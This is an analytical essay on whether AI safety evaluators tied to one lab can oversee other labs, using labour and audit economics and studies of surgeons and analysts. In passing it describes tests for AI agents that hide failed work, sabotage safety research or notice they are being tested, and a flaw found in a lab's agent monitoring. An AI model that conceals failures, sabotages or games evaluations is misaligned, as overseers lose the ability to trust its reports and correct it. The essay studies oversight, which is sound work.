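# Whether AI safety evaluators trained on one lab's tooling can independently oversee other labs

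## What AI safety evaluators do and how they become tied to one lab

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous or tends to behave in ways that could cause harm. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether the model could help an amateur break into a company's network. Others measure conduct, such as whether it deceives its users or deliberately does a task badly. The companies that build the most capable models, or labs (the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), run these tests on their own models before release. Outside organisations run them too, so far mostly by invitation, but that is starting to change. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists an Illinois law of July 2026 that requires large developers to undergo a yearly independent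 audit from 2028.

Many evaluators learn their trade with one lab's software, money or staff. This could weaken their oversight in two ways. Their skills may not carry over to other labs' models, and they may be less free or less willing to publish bad news about the lab that trained them.

### One test from start to finish

Evaluators use three kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as experimental design, statistics and threat modelling, is useful anywhere. Knowledge of a particular piece of software is useful for as long as the evaluator works with that software. Lab-specific knowledge, such as how a developer's internal logs are laid out, what quirks its models have and which engineer to ask, is useful only at that developer. Labour economists have formal models of skills that lose their value outside one firm.

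Suppose a lab called Northmere is about to release a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself over many steps. Northmere claims that the agent reports when it cannot finish a job and does not present broken work as complete. An outside evaluator has three weeks to test this claim.

She first asks who would be hurt if the claim were false, and how. For example, a hospital might install a software patch that the agent described as tested. This is threat modelling, and almost all of it is general knowledge. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, build each evaluation around a specific pathway to harm. They also write down their methods, scoring rules and a draft of the report before testing begins, a practice similar to preregistration in clinical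 research. The only lab-specific part of this stage is small but easy to get wrong. She has to establish exactly what Northmere's engineers mean by "finish" and whether the version being tested is the one customers will get.

She then writes 40 programming jobs that nobody could complete as specified, because a file is missing or two requirements contradict each other. She also writes 40 ordinary jobs as controls, in case the agent always declares failure. She runs each impossible job ten times, for a total of 400 runs. A good experimental psychologist could do most of this. She would still need Northmere to tell her whether similar jobs appeared in the model's training.

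To run the jobs she needs a harness, often called a scaffold, which is the software that puts a model to work on a task by giving it prompts, tools, memory and a budget. Much of what she has to learn is specific to that software. She has to know what her harness does when a command hangs, or when the agent's working notes outgrow its memory, since either can look like misconduct in the results. She also needs some knowledge specific to the lab, because customers will use the agent inside Northmere's own product and it may behave differently anywhere else. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, when they tested whether models would sabotage safety research. To make the tests realistic, they imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by intercepting its traffic and working out its tools from the requests. On ordinary jobs,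 the best of the models they asked could tell the imitation from real use only 62% of the time. Evaluators would have to repeat that work to imitate a different company's product.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability or its real tendencies. Our evaluator varies the wording of the jobs, adds a deadline, and raises the budget. She tunes all this on a separate set of jobs, because tuning on the test jobs could make the agent look better or worse than it is. That precaution applies to any model, but much of the rest depends on knowing the particular model, and the people who know it best work at Northmere. AISI's staff concluded early on that outside testers need regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the company team that has the most experience evaluating the model. They wanted to hear about elicitation techniques in particular, and to see internal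 results so they could calibrate their own.

Reading 400 long records is slow, so the evaluator first has a grading model, a language model that scores another model's output, flag suspected concealment. It flags 18 records. She reads them all and finds 6 real cases and 12 false alarms. She then reads a random 100 of the 382 records it did not flag and finds one concealed failure. One miss in 100 suggests about four in all 382, so her best estimate is 10 cases in 400, or 2.5%. That estimate is uncertain because it relies on a single miss. The usual 95% interval for the miss rate runs from almost zero to 5.4%, and the upper end would mean about 21 missed cases and a true rate near 7%. Northmere's claim is false at either end of the range, but the evaluator can't tell by how much.

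False alarms on this scale are plausible. The grading model that Souly and colleagues used flagged a small share of runs as sabotage, and when people read a sample of the flagged runs, they rejected every one. In most of them, the model under test had given a sensible reason for a choice that was merely second-best. Judging such cases takes general skill, a decent log viewer and access to the model's reasoning. Souly and colleagues could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. They recorded no cases of GPT-5 mentioning, unprompted, that it might be in a test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases even with its reasoning switched off. They add that they had less visibility into GPT-5, which also writes less while it works, so the zero may mean very little.

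Evaluators finish by writing a report that gives their estimate and its limits, and they usually check it with the developer. By this stage, it helps a lot to know whom to ask and what to ask them. For example, the nonprofit METR reviewed one of Anthropic's own risk reports in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Its staff used five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions, and they tried to mark every conclusion that rested on evidence the public could not see.

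An evaluation stack consists of the harness, tasks, elicitation methods, grading model, log viewer and underlying infrastructure. These parts can come from different sources.

### Who does the testing

In-house teams work for the developer, so they are not independent. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the leading labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says these teams have deep knowledge of their own systems. It describes the role of outsiders as confirming the in-house work, testing the same claims by different methods, and supplying expertise the lab lacks. In-house teams matter to this report mainly because people leave them and become evaluators elsewhere.

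Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. Private evaluators include METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which looks for models that scheme against their users. Kalkar and colleagues point out that a company typically either opts in to such work or commissions and pays for it, and controls the terms in both cases. Government institutes, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are publicly funded and can use secret information about threats, but they do not automatically get better access, as the GPT-5 case shows.

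Embedded evaluators are third-party staff who work inside the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) defines the arrangement by "employee-like access" to internal systems, staff and documents, whereas most outside testers only send the model questions through an external interface. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own internal agents. The exercise exposed a flaw that METR described as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Such knowledge is very valuable for overseeing Anthropic but hard to apply at other labs. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators more widely.

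The type of work matters as much as the type of employer. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes people who generate facts by running tests from people who analyse evidence, much of it supplied by the company, and he suspects that the two need quite different skills. He also sorts past projects by how easily their results compare across developers. He rates METR's and AISI's tests of dangerous capabilities as easy to compare, and the test of Anthropic's monitoring as hard. This is one practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the layers above, in that evaluators can take less of their work to other labs when a test depends more on one lab's internal systems.

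### How an evaluator becomes tied to a lab

Evaluators most obviously become tied to a lab by having worked there. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and heavily overlapping with the staff of the leading labs. They say the two groups share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Charnock and colleagues accept this overlap, and think that barring everyone with a past connection would be impractical and undesirable while so few people can do the work.

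Fellowships can also tie evaluators to one lab, through money, mentors, research taste and the prospect of a job. Since early 2025, Anthropic has taken more than 200 people into a four-month programme in which its researchers pitch project ideas and fellows choose among them. Each fellow gets about $15,000 a month for computing. More than 35% of past fellows went on to join Anthropic full-time, and others went into safety work elsewhere. But fellows may not become fluent in Anthropic's internal software. According to a notice that the University of Chicago posted for its students, they work mainly with outside resources such as open-source models and public interfaces. OpenAI gives the fellows in its own safety programme no access to internal systems. These programmes therefore affect evaluators' independence far more than whether their skills transfer to other labs.

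Charnock and colleagues favour keeping evaluators continuously embedded with a developer, partly because those who stay build up knowledge of its systems and don't have to start again each time. They also expect closeness to the developer to threaten the evaluators' independence. Rotating evaluators would help protect that independence, but each new evaluator would have to learn the systems again.

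An evaluator can also become tied to a lab by adopting its tools, even without meeting anyone who works there. Petri, which came out of the Anthropic fellowship, is a free program in which one model (the auditor) plays the users and surroundings of the model being tested, while another (the judge) scores the result. Anthropic released it in October 2025, and AISI made it a major part of its sabotage testing. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at the launch that Petri is built on Inspect, AISI's own open-source framework. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that also houses Inspect, so that people will see its results as neutral. Petri is hard to describe as "one lab's tooling" because it builds on a government framework and a nonprofit now develops it. The handover also leaves some ties to Anthropic in place. In the AISI study, the auditor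 was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Souly and colleagues picked because it did best in their early trials.

### Portability and independence

Portability is how much of an evaluator's effectiveness survives a move to another lab's models and systems. Independence is the freedom to choose methods, reach conclusions and publish them without undue influence from the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar for independent evaluation. It also requires freedom from undue influence by whoever supplies the computers and tools, the practical capacity to run and repeat tests, and institutions that can keep the work going. It holds that meeting one of these requirements does not make up for failing another.

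AISI's sabotage study shows that an evaluator can be independent without its work being portable between labs. AISI belongs to a government rather than to Anthropic or OpenAI, yet its staff learned less about GPT-5 than about Claude. Differences in access caused the shortfall, so retraining would not have fixed it. Anyone comparing an evaluator's work at two labs needs to account for such differences before attributing a gap to skill.

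Kalkar and colleagues give the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as an example of the opposite failure. The agencies could apply their methods to any bank's securities, but the banks paid them, and a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could go to another. An AI evaluator with excellent general skills but few clients could end up in the same position.

The cleanest test of whether an evaluator's skills carry over between labs would be to plant the same flaws in two labs' models, give the same evaluator equal access to both, and count the flaws she finds in each. The worry that her skills don't carry over is sound if she finds fewer at the unfamiliar lab and catches up once its staff have briefed her, but not if she does equally well from the first week. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is modest evidence against the worry, since METR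 assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. It shows that one organisation can work at four labs in a month, but not whether it worked equally well at each.

Evaluators' ties to a lab would appear to compromise their independence if they wrote milder reports than evaluators without ties did on the same evidence, if findings disappeared after a developer objected, or if evaluators lost access after a harsh report. Unwelcome findings from evaluators who depend on the lab suggest the opposite. METR's published criticism of Anthropic's monitoring is one example, though it does not rule out that other findings went unpublished. How much an evaluator stands to lose is easier to observe. Shlegeris writes that a break in official relations with developers would be a pity for Redwood but would not threaten its existence. Few organisations that depend on income from commissioned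 tests could say the same.

If evaluators who know a lab well write more favourable reports about it, they may be lenient towards friends, or they may correctly recognise as harmless a quirk that would alarm a stranger. The tone of the reports isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Someone also has to know what was wrong with the model, either from flaws planted in it or from what happened after its release.

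## What economic theory predicts about skill and independence

Economists have studied both skill and independence for decades, though almost never with AI evaluators in mind. Labour economists study how much of a worker's skill keeps its value when she changes employer, and accounting researchers study when an auditor will report against the company that pays her. Linda DeAngelo, an accounting researcher, connected the two questions in 1981. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) restates her definition of audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it.

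An evaluator who finds 90% of serious faults but publishes only half of what she finds reveals 45% of them. A less skilled evaluator who finds 60% and publishes them all reveals more. The theory can't supply such percentages for real evaluators, but it does predict which way they should move when an evaluator has close ties to one lab.

### Who pays for which skills

*Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) divides on-the-job training into general and specific. General training is useful at many other firms, as when a doctor trained at one hospital uses the same skills at another. Specific training raises a worker's output more at the firm that provides it than elsewhere, and completely specific training adds nothing elsewhere. For an AI evaluator, training in experimental design is general, while training in the layout of the logs at Northmere, the imaginary lab from the previous section,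 is almost completely specific.

Becker then worked out who would pay for each. If training raises a worker's output equally everywhere, competing employers will bid her wage up by the full amount, and the firm that trained her gets nothing back. So it will offer general training only if she bears the cost, usually by accepting lower pay while she learns. Specific training doesn't raise the wage she could get elsewhere, so the firm could pay for all of it and keep all the gain. But she might then quit and take the firm's investment with her. If she had paid instead, she would lose her own investment when the firm dismissed her. Becker concluded that the two would share both the cost and the return:

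W = MP − (1 − a)C

Here W is the trainee's wage, MP is what she could have produced if she had spent the time working, C is the full cost of the training, and a is the firm's share of the return. Suppose she could have produced 100 and the training costs 20. If the training is completely general, a = 0 and her wage is 80. If it is specific and the firm collects 60% of the return, the firm also bears 60% of the cost, and her wage is 92.

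Loewenstein and Spletzer, however, found in a long-running survey of young Americans that employers often pay the explicit costs of training that looks general, such as outside seminars and vocational courses. AI labs do the same when they fund fellowships. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002) offers one explanation by showing that an employer who can also give specific training has a reason to invest in general training, because the two investments support each other.

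Becker's own paper contains another explanation, which I think fits the fellowships better.

 

Gary Becker classed spending to find out how good a worker is as a firm-specific investment, provided the firm can keep what it learns from its rivals. A fellowship also serves as a long interview, and many of Anthropic's fellows later joined the company. If a lab funds a fellowship mainly to learn how good the fellows are, the skills they gain can still be fully portable.

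Becker also noticed that specificity depends on the market as well as on the skill. Where one employer faces no competition for a kind of labour, nearly all training is in effect specific to that employer, because workers can't use it anywhere else. Skill at testing the most advanced models falls between general and specific, since only a handful of companies build them.

### The same skills in different proportions

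Convincing examples of firm-specific skill are scarce, which weakens it as an explanation. Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, remarked that economists fall back on examples such as knowing where the restrooms are and whom to ask for things. He doubted that such knowledge could explain why many studies find that wages rise almost as much with years at one firm as with years of work in general.

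Lazear's alternative, published in final form in 2009, assumes that every skill is useful at several firms, rather than specific to one, but that firms use skills in different proportions. His example is a small Silicon Valley company that sold tax software and needed managers who knew some tax law, some economics and some Java programming. Many employers want each of these skills, but a manager who leaves will struggle to find another firm that wants all three in the same mix.

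With two skills, the model is one line:

output = wA + (1 − w)B

A and B are the worker's levels of the two skills, and w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the firm puts on A. In this example, A is experimental design and B is skill with internal tooling, such as searching a developer's logs and tracing what its agents did. Northmere lets evaluators inside, where they do much of their work on its own systems, so w is 0.4. Another imaginary lab, Calder, only lets outsiders question its models through an external interface, so w is 0.8. Ines has worked with internal tooling for years and has A = 6 and B = 10. Tomas came from experimental psychology and has A = 9 and B = 5.

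| Evaluator | Output at Northmere (w = 0.4) | Output at Calder (w = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Ines (A = 6, B = 10) | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Tomas (A = 9, B = 5) | 6.6 | 8.2 |

Ines produces 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.4 at Northmere and 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8 at Calder, so moving lowers her output by 1.6, or 19%. Tomas gains 1.6 by making the same move. In general, the loss from moving between two labs with weights w₁ and w₂ is (w₁ − w₂)(A − B), which is zero if the labs weight the skills alike or the evaluator is equally good at both. Ines outperforms Tomas at Northmere but not at Calder, so anyone who chose between them based on their work at Northmere would send the wrong person to Calder.

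In Lazear's model, people choose which skills to build before they know whether they will stay at their present firm. They put effort into each skill according to a blend of its weight at that firm and its average weight elsewhere, and the present firm counts more the likelier they are to stay. Suppose that each extra point of skill takes more effort than the last, and that the resulting A and B always add up to 15. An evaluator who is certain to stay at Northmere will choose A = 6 and B = 9, and will lose 1.2 if she is forced to move to Calder. An evaluator who expects an even chance of moving will choose A = 9 and B = 6, and will gain 1.2 if she moves there. An evaluator with a 75% chance of staying will build the two skills equally.

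So a rule that evaluators must rotate between labs would change what they learn even before anyone moved. Long postings would shift their learning the other way, towards their current lab. If Ines has an 80% chance of staying at Northmere each year, she starts with a 64% chance of being there two years later. After she has stayed the first year, her chance of staying through the second is 80%, so she has more reason to focus her learning on Northmere. Lazear derives this drift as a general result. It is a drawback of the continuous embedding that Charnock and colleagues favour.

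His simulations suggest what drives the size of the loss. With a 30% chance of staying and weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, the part of earnings that depended on staying was a tenth as large as the part that workers kept when they moved. Raising the chance of staying to 90% tripled that ratio, as did replacing the even spread with firms that each valued only one of the two skills. Both changes together raised it to nine-tenths. These ratios are properties of the model, and the next section covers measured losses among professionals who moved.

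Lazear also predicts smaller losses where workers have more employers to choose from, since a leaver can pick the job that suits her best. If a third lab had w = 0.5, Ines would produce 8.0 there and lose only 0.4. Lazear expects larger losses in new industries that combine skills in unusual ways. AI evaluation is a new field with few labs, so both factors suggest larger losses. More choice would also protect the evaluator's career better than it protects the public, because somebody still has to test Calder's models even if Ines avoids Calder.

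The model adds the skills together, so Tomas would still score 7.2 at Calder if he had no tooling skill at all. In reality, an evaluator who cannot get a harness to run produces nothing, however good his experimental design. Where one skill is useless without the other, moving could reduce an evaluator's output far more than the formula implies.

### Skills that belong to a task

Gibbons and Waldman (2003), in *Enriching a Theory of Wage and Promotion Dynamics Inside Firms*, argue that much of the skill people gain at work is specific to the task rather than the employer. When a firm promotes a worker to new tasks, some of her skill goes unused even though she stays at the same firm. They use this idea to explain why groups of workers who join a firm at low wages still earn less than average years later. Groups start in different jobs, and workers who start in lower jobs build skills they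 cannot fully use after promotion.

On this view, an evaluator's skills are tied more to the work than to the lab. Buck Shlegeris distinguishes people who run tests from people who analyse a company's evidence, and these are different tasks. Ines might lose little of the use of her skill if she read agent logs at another lab that opened its systems to her, but a good deal if she stayed at Northmere and wrote critiques of its risk reports. *How general is human capital?* applied the idea to data on tasks in many occupations, and found that skills were more portable than earlier work had suggested and that people tend to move to jobs with similar tasks.

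Lazear's account fits evaluators best if its skills are tasks of the kind Gibbons and Waldman describe. Other labs also need most of the work the evaluator did in the Northmere test, and the small remainder fits Becker's concept of completely specific training well.

The two kinds of loss can occur together. Suppose that half of Ines's tooling skill is knowledge of Northmere's own systems. At Calder her B then falls from 10 to 5, and her output is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8. Of her total loss of 2.6, the different mix of work accounts for 1.6 and the useless knowledge for 1.0. A good briefing from Calder's engineers might restore the 1.0 fairly quickly, but it would not restore the 1.6, because Ines would still be an average experimental designer in a job that is mostly experimental design.

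Calder could remove most of that loss by opening its systems as far as Northmere does. A tax-software company's mix of skills follows from its product, but a lab partly sets w through the access it grants. With more access, Calder's w would fall towards 0.4, and a well-briefed Ines would be nearly as productive there as before. Limited access may therefore explain some of what looks like a shortage of portable skill. These weights are invented, and estimating real ones would require records of how evaluators at several labs spend their time and which work finds faults.

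### How a tool locks in its users

An evaluator can also become attached to a tool, whichever lab she is testing. A switching cost is what a person or organisation loses in time, money or quality by changing tool, supplier or client. The economist Paul Klemperer's *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) set out the standard theory, distinguishing the trouble of making a change, the effort of learning again, and costs that sellers create deliberately, such as rewards for repeat customers. Even if two products are equally good for a new user, someone who has learned one may find the other much less attractive. Sellers therefore have a reason to compete hard for new customers with low prices and to charge them more once they are less likely to switch.

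Suppose that a new harness would save Ines two days on every evaluation, but that learning it and rewriting her tasks would take 30 working days. She would need 15 evaluations to make up that time, which is three years' work at five a year. Unless she expects to stay in the field longer than that, she is right to keep the worse harness. A newcomer has to learn one or the other, so she will choose the better one unless her teachers have chosen for her. The tool people learn in training therefore has a lasting advantage.

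Evaluators who switch software face a problem that most users don't, because scores from two harnesses may not be comparable. An organisation that switches must either rerun its old tests or give up its record of how models have changed over time.

Klemperer's account of sellers who profit by raising prices does not apply directly to a free auditing tool such as Petri. The tool's maker can still influence users through its defaults, including which behaviours count as misconduct and which model does the grading. Open code limits that influence, because users can change the defaults or develop their own version. But they have to notice the defaults first, which is harder for someone who has only ever used one tool.

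Evaluators who rely on one tool are not necessarily tied to one lab. AISI's Inspect, for example, runs models from many developers, so an evaluator who knows no other tool could still use it at different labs. The problem arises when a tool works better on one developer's models or depends on that developer's internal systems.

### Why start-up costs give the client leverage

Switching costs also tie clients to evaluators, and DeAngelo's argument about independence starts from this. In a simple example that ignores interest, a yearly evaluation of Northmere costs 100 for an organisation that already knows the company. A newcomer must spend another 80 in its first year to learn the systems and build test environments. Northmere wants five yearly evaluations and invites bids.

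After the first year, the organisation that won the contract has a cost advantage. A rival taking over the remaining four years would have to cover 400 in running costs and 80 in start-up costs, so it would need to charge 120 a year. The incumbent can therefore charge 120 for work that costs it 100. The extra 20 a year is a quasi-rent, the surplus an incumbent earns from a client because it has already paid its start-up costs.

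Every bidder expects those four payments of 20. Competition pushes the first-year price down until the whole contract just breaks even, so the winner charges 100 for a first year that costs it 180. Auditors call this low-balling. DeAngelo argued that the low price is a symptom of the trouble rather than its source. By the end of the first year, the evaluator has spent the money and can't get it back by being lenient. But the 80 still to come can sway it, because Northmere can take that away by hiring someone else.

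Now suppose the evaluator finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, Northmere ends the contract and the evaluator loses 80. If it conceals the fault, there is a 0.4 chance that the truth comes out and the evaluator's other clients leave. Those clients are worth 240 in future rents, so concealing it has an expected cost of 0.4 × 240 = 96. That is more than 80, so the evaluator reports the fault. An evaluator with no other clients loses 80 by reporting and nothing by concealing, so it conceals the fault.

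DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones, because the rents from their other clients act as a "collateral bond" against cheating. The bond has to be fairly large. If every client is worth 80, an evaluator with three other clients will report, but one with two others will not, because its expected cost of staying silent is 64, less than the 80 at stake. If the chance of discovery falls to 0.2, even an evaluator with five other clients is indifferent between reporting and staying silent. An evaluator of advanced AI models may not be able to find that many large clients.

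This calculation leaves out conscience and assumes that Northmere is certain to dismiss an evaluator who reports. If the chance of dismissal were one half, reporting would cost 40, and two other clients would be enough to keep the evaluator honest. *Audit Pricing and Independence* (Magee and Tseng, 1990) is the standard reference for a broader reply, that quasi-rents harm independence only under narrow conditions. The conditions may be narrow because a client gains nothing by replacing its auditor if the next one will report the same fault. Suppose that hiding the fault is worth 100 to Northmere and that changing evaluators costs it 30. Dismissing the evaluator is then worthwhile only if Northmere thinks the replacement is more than 30% likely to keep quiet.

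That reply is weaker for AI evaluation than for accounting. A listed company must have an auditor, but a lab that dislikes its evaluator can usually do without one, so it doesn't need to find another who is willing to keep quiet. Illinois's audit law will require the large developers it covers to have an auditor, but they will still be able to look for a more accommodating one, much as banks once shopped for credit ratings.

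Simunic and Stein objected to DeAngelo's assumption that auditors face a significant learning curve. Nobody had shown this when they wrote, and without a learning curve there are no quasi-rents. Start-up costs are more plausible for embedded AI evaluators, given how much METR's work on Anthropic's monitoring depended on knowing the company's infrastructure. But labs also change their systems quickly. If Northmere rebuilt everything each year, the incumbent would have to start again along with its rivals and would have no advantage over them.

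High fees are also weak evidence of quasi-rents. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (2018) describes earlier research in which clients who paid unusually high audit fees kept paying them after they changed auditor. This suggests that some clients are expensive to audit. Similarly, a lab may pay its evaluator high fees because its systems are complicated.

### Does the bond hold?

Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested DeAngelo's reasoning inside the five largest accounting firms. Measured by clients' sales, even the largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of a whole firm's business. But local offices signed the contracts and issued the reports, and an average client made up about 8% of an office's business. If dependence on fees made auditors lenient, the leniency should have appeared in the offices.

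Reynolds and Francis examined which of 2,439 American companies that had lost money or had negative cash flow in 1996 received a formal warning from their auditors that they might not survive another year. Companies that mattered more to their auditor's local office were more likely to get the warning. In a broader sample, such clients also had less room to inflate their earnings through accounting estimates. Reynolds and Francis concluded that auditors were protecting themselves from lawsuits and damage to their reputations, both of which are worse when a large client fails.

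This is evidence against the simple prediction that auditors are more lenient with valuable clients. But the study's design assumes that auditors treated their small clients objectively, so it could not have detected leniency towards everyone. Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms, sent the draft to the US securities regulator to argue that dependence on fees was not a sound reason for new restrictions. Within two years, Enron had failed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, another of the five, had collapsed. Andersen had a very large bond in DeAngelo's sense, but it did not prevent the disaster.

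*An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* (Antle, Griffin and colleagues, 1997), written for the American accountants' professional body, puts more weight on legal liability. In 1993 the six largest accounting firms spent more than $1 billion on judgments, settlements and legal defence. In the calculation above, the risk of damages can deter an evaluator from hiding a fault, just as the risk of losing other clients can. With the same 0.4 chance of discovery, an evaluator with no other clients would report the fault if being found out would cost it more than 200 in damages. Most AI evaluators have neither a long list of clients nor much experience of being sued, so the Reynolds and Francis result may not apply to them.

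As with the local offices, an evaluator's dependence on a lab should be judged at the level of the team that writes the reports. An organisation with six clients may contain a team of three people that has worked with only one of those clients.

### When the rent is access

Some evaluators take no fee from the labs they test, but a lab can still deny them access to its next model, internal documents and staff. That access brings them publications, recruits and influence, and donors may fund them because of it. Like an auditor, an unpaid evaluator has spent time learning the lab's systems and benefits from that work only if the relationship continues, so continued access is its quasi-rent.

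Low-balling probably has a counterpart in AI safety evaluation. Organisations that compete for access cannot offer a lower fee when the fee is already zero, but they can accept worse terms, such as a shorter test, a narrower question or a right for the lab to review the report before publication. Unlike an auditor's first-year loss, which does not affect its later judgement, these terms continue to restrict the evaluator's work while the contract lasts.

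A lab can also reduce an evaluator's access gradually, whereas a company that dismisses its auditor does so publicly and prompts questions from investors. The lab can answer the evaluator's questions more slowly, or invite it a week later than last time, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether the lab is punishing the evaluator or is just busy.

DeAngelo's bond may even discourage an evaluator from reporting faults. The bond works because an auditor's other clients want investors to trust its signature, and they leave when it loses that trust. The same holds for AI if other labs value an evaluator for its credibility. But if they would rather avoid a harsh evaluator, reporting a fault at Northmere also puts the evaluator's access to other labs at risk. If the earlier example includes a 0.2 chance that the evaluator loses its other clients by reporting, then reporting has an expected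 cost of 80 + 0.2 × 240 = 128, against 96 for concealment, and the evaluator with many clients conceals the fault after all. The bond's effect therefore depends heavily on whether governments, customers and insurers reward labs for having a credible evaluator.

Individual evaluators also earn rents. In Becker's theory, a worker with firm-specific training earns more at her current firm than she could elsewhere, so she loses by leaving. If Ines's pay and standing depend on her output, her fit with Northmere is worth 1.6 to her as long as Northmere gives her access. Tomas would be better off at Calder anyway, so Northmere has no such leverage over him. By this reasoning, the evaluator most likely to find a fault in Northmere's internal systems also has the most to lose by publishing it. Replacing Ines with Tomas would reduce Northmere's leverage but also make the search for faults less effective.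 An employer could reduce the leverage without weakening the search by promising Ines equally good work elsewhere after a harsh report.

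## How performance changes when professionals change employer or tools

Ines's 19% loss on moving from Northmere to Calder was based on invented numbers, but researchers have measured real losses among heart surgeons, stock analysts and hospital staff who had to learn new software. None of these people test AI models, so how far each result applies to AI safety evaluators depends on what the people studied kept and left behind when they changed employer or tools.

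### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Most studies of movers compare a person's work before and after the move, so they have to separate the effect of the new workplace from the effect of time, since people also gain experience. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, avoided this problem by studying people who worked in several places during the same period. Most heart surgeons in Pennsylvania were contractors, and in an average quarter about 30% of them operated at two or more hospitals. The hospitals employed the nurses, anaesthetists and technicians, so a surgeon usually worked with a different team at each hospital.

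The 2003 working paper, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, covers every coronary bypass patient in the state in 1994 and 1995. That makes more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. Slightly simplified, its main equation is:

log-odds of death = b₁ × operations here + b₂ × operations elsewhere + controls

"Operations here" is the number of bypass operations the surgeon performed at the same hospital in the previous quarter, and "operations elsewhere" is the number performed at other hospitals in that quarter. The controls include the patient's age and illnesses and earlier death rates among the surgeon's and the hospital's patients. Surgeons who operate more tend to lose fewer patients, so both b₁ and b₂ should be negative. If practice carried over fully between hospitals, they should also be equal.

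Huckman and Pisano estimated b₁, the coefficient for a surgeon's operations at the same hospital, at −0.0106 and b₂, the coefficient for operations elsewhere, at −0.0003. An extra 18 operations a quarter at the same hospital was associated with a drop of 0.33 percentage points in an average patient's risk of death, from a baseline of 1.8%. An extra 10 operations elsewhere was associated with a drop of only 0.01 points.

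The second estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.010 to +0.009, so practice elsewhere might help nearly as much as practice here, or not at all. The direct comparison is firmer. If the two kinds of practice were equally useful, a gap this large would turn up only about 3% of the time. The data therefore show that practice did not carry over fully, though some of it may have.

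The equation also gives a rough estimate of the effect of a complete move. The average patient's surgeon had performed 32 bypass operations at that hospital in the previous quarter. If that surgeon moved to a hospital where they had not recently operated, their patients' risk of death would rise from 1.8% to about 2.5%, an increase of 40%. Dividing time between hospitals has a smaller effect. Huckman and Pisano calculated that a surgeon with a 60/40 split between two hospitals could cut a 3% death rate by about a tenth by operating only at the main one, assuming that the hospitals were equally good.

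The gap may exist because surgeons work better with a familiar team and equipment, or because busy surgeons have enough influence to get the best anaesthetists. Huckman and Pisano tried to separate these explanations by adding the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations as a measure of influence. This shrank b₁ by about a fifth and left it clearly different from zero, but the gap between b₁ and b₂ was no longer statistically convincing. They describe their evidence on this point as suggestive. Volume could also be partly a result of quality, if doctors send more patients to a surgeon who does well at a particular hospital. Counting operations from the previous quarter reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

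Both explanations have a counterpart in AI evaluation. An evaluator who has spent months inside Northmere knows its logs, and its engineers probably answer her messages sooner than a newcomer's. But unlike a surgeon, who can't bring the operating team along, an evaluator can usually bring her harness. The surgeons are therefore more like embedded evaluators, who depend on the lab's people and systems, than like other outside testers.

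### Analysts who change bank

*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) examines how star analysts, the leading researchers of company shares, performed after changing employer. On average, their performance fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. An earlier version (Groysberg and Nanda, 2004) describes the data as a panel of analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996.

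The decline varied widely among analysts. It was largest among those who moved to a less capable bank and those who moved alone. Analysts who moved between equally capable banks also did worse, but only for two years. Groysberg and colleagues found no significant decline, early or late, among those who moved to a more capable bank or took colleagues with them.

An analyst who joins a better bank loses familiar colleagues but gains better resources. The two effects may cancel out, so stable performance after a move up doesn't show that skill is fully portable. The same could happen to an evaluator who moved from Calder to Northmere. She would know nothing about Northmere's systems at first, but she could see far more of them.

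Two kinds of selection complicate the result. Any group chosen for exceptional performance tends to do less well afterwards, whether or not its members move, so stars who moved should be compared with stars who stayed. That tendency cannot easily explain why the decline depended on the destination, which is more likely to reflect how banks and analysts choose each other. A strong bank may hire analysts who are still improving, and an analyst who can persuade a whole team to leave may be unusually good. Because nobody assigned analysts to banks at random, a lab that copied the successful moves might not get the same results.

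### What wages show about tasks and occupations

Many of the surgeons and analysts did the same job less well in a new place, but studies of wages suggest that changing employer matters much less than changing the kind of work. *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital* (Kambourov and Manovskii, 2009) found that five years in an occupation was associated with wages 12% to 20% higher, other things being equal. Once occupational experience was taken into account, years with the same employer or in the same industry explained relatively little. A 2004 version of the paper used a long-running American household survey whose staff had gone back and recoded people's past occupations, which matters because inconsistent coding can look like a change of occupation.

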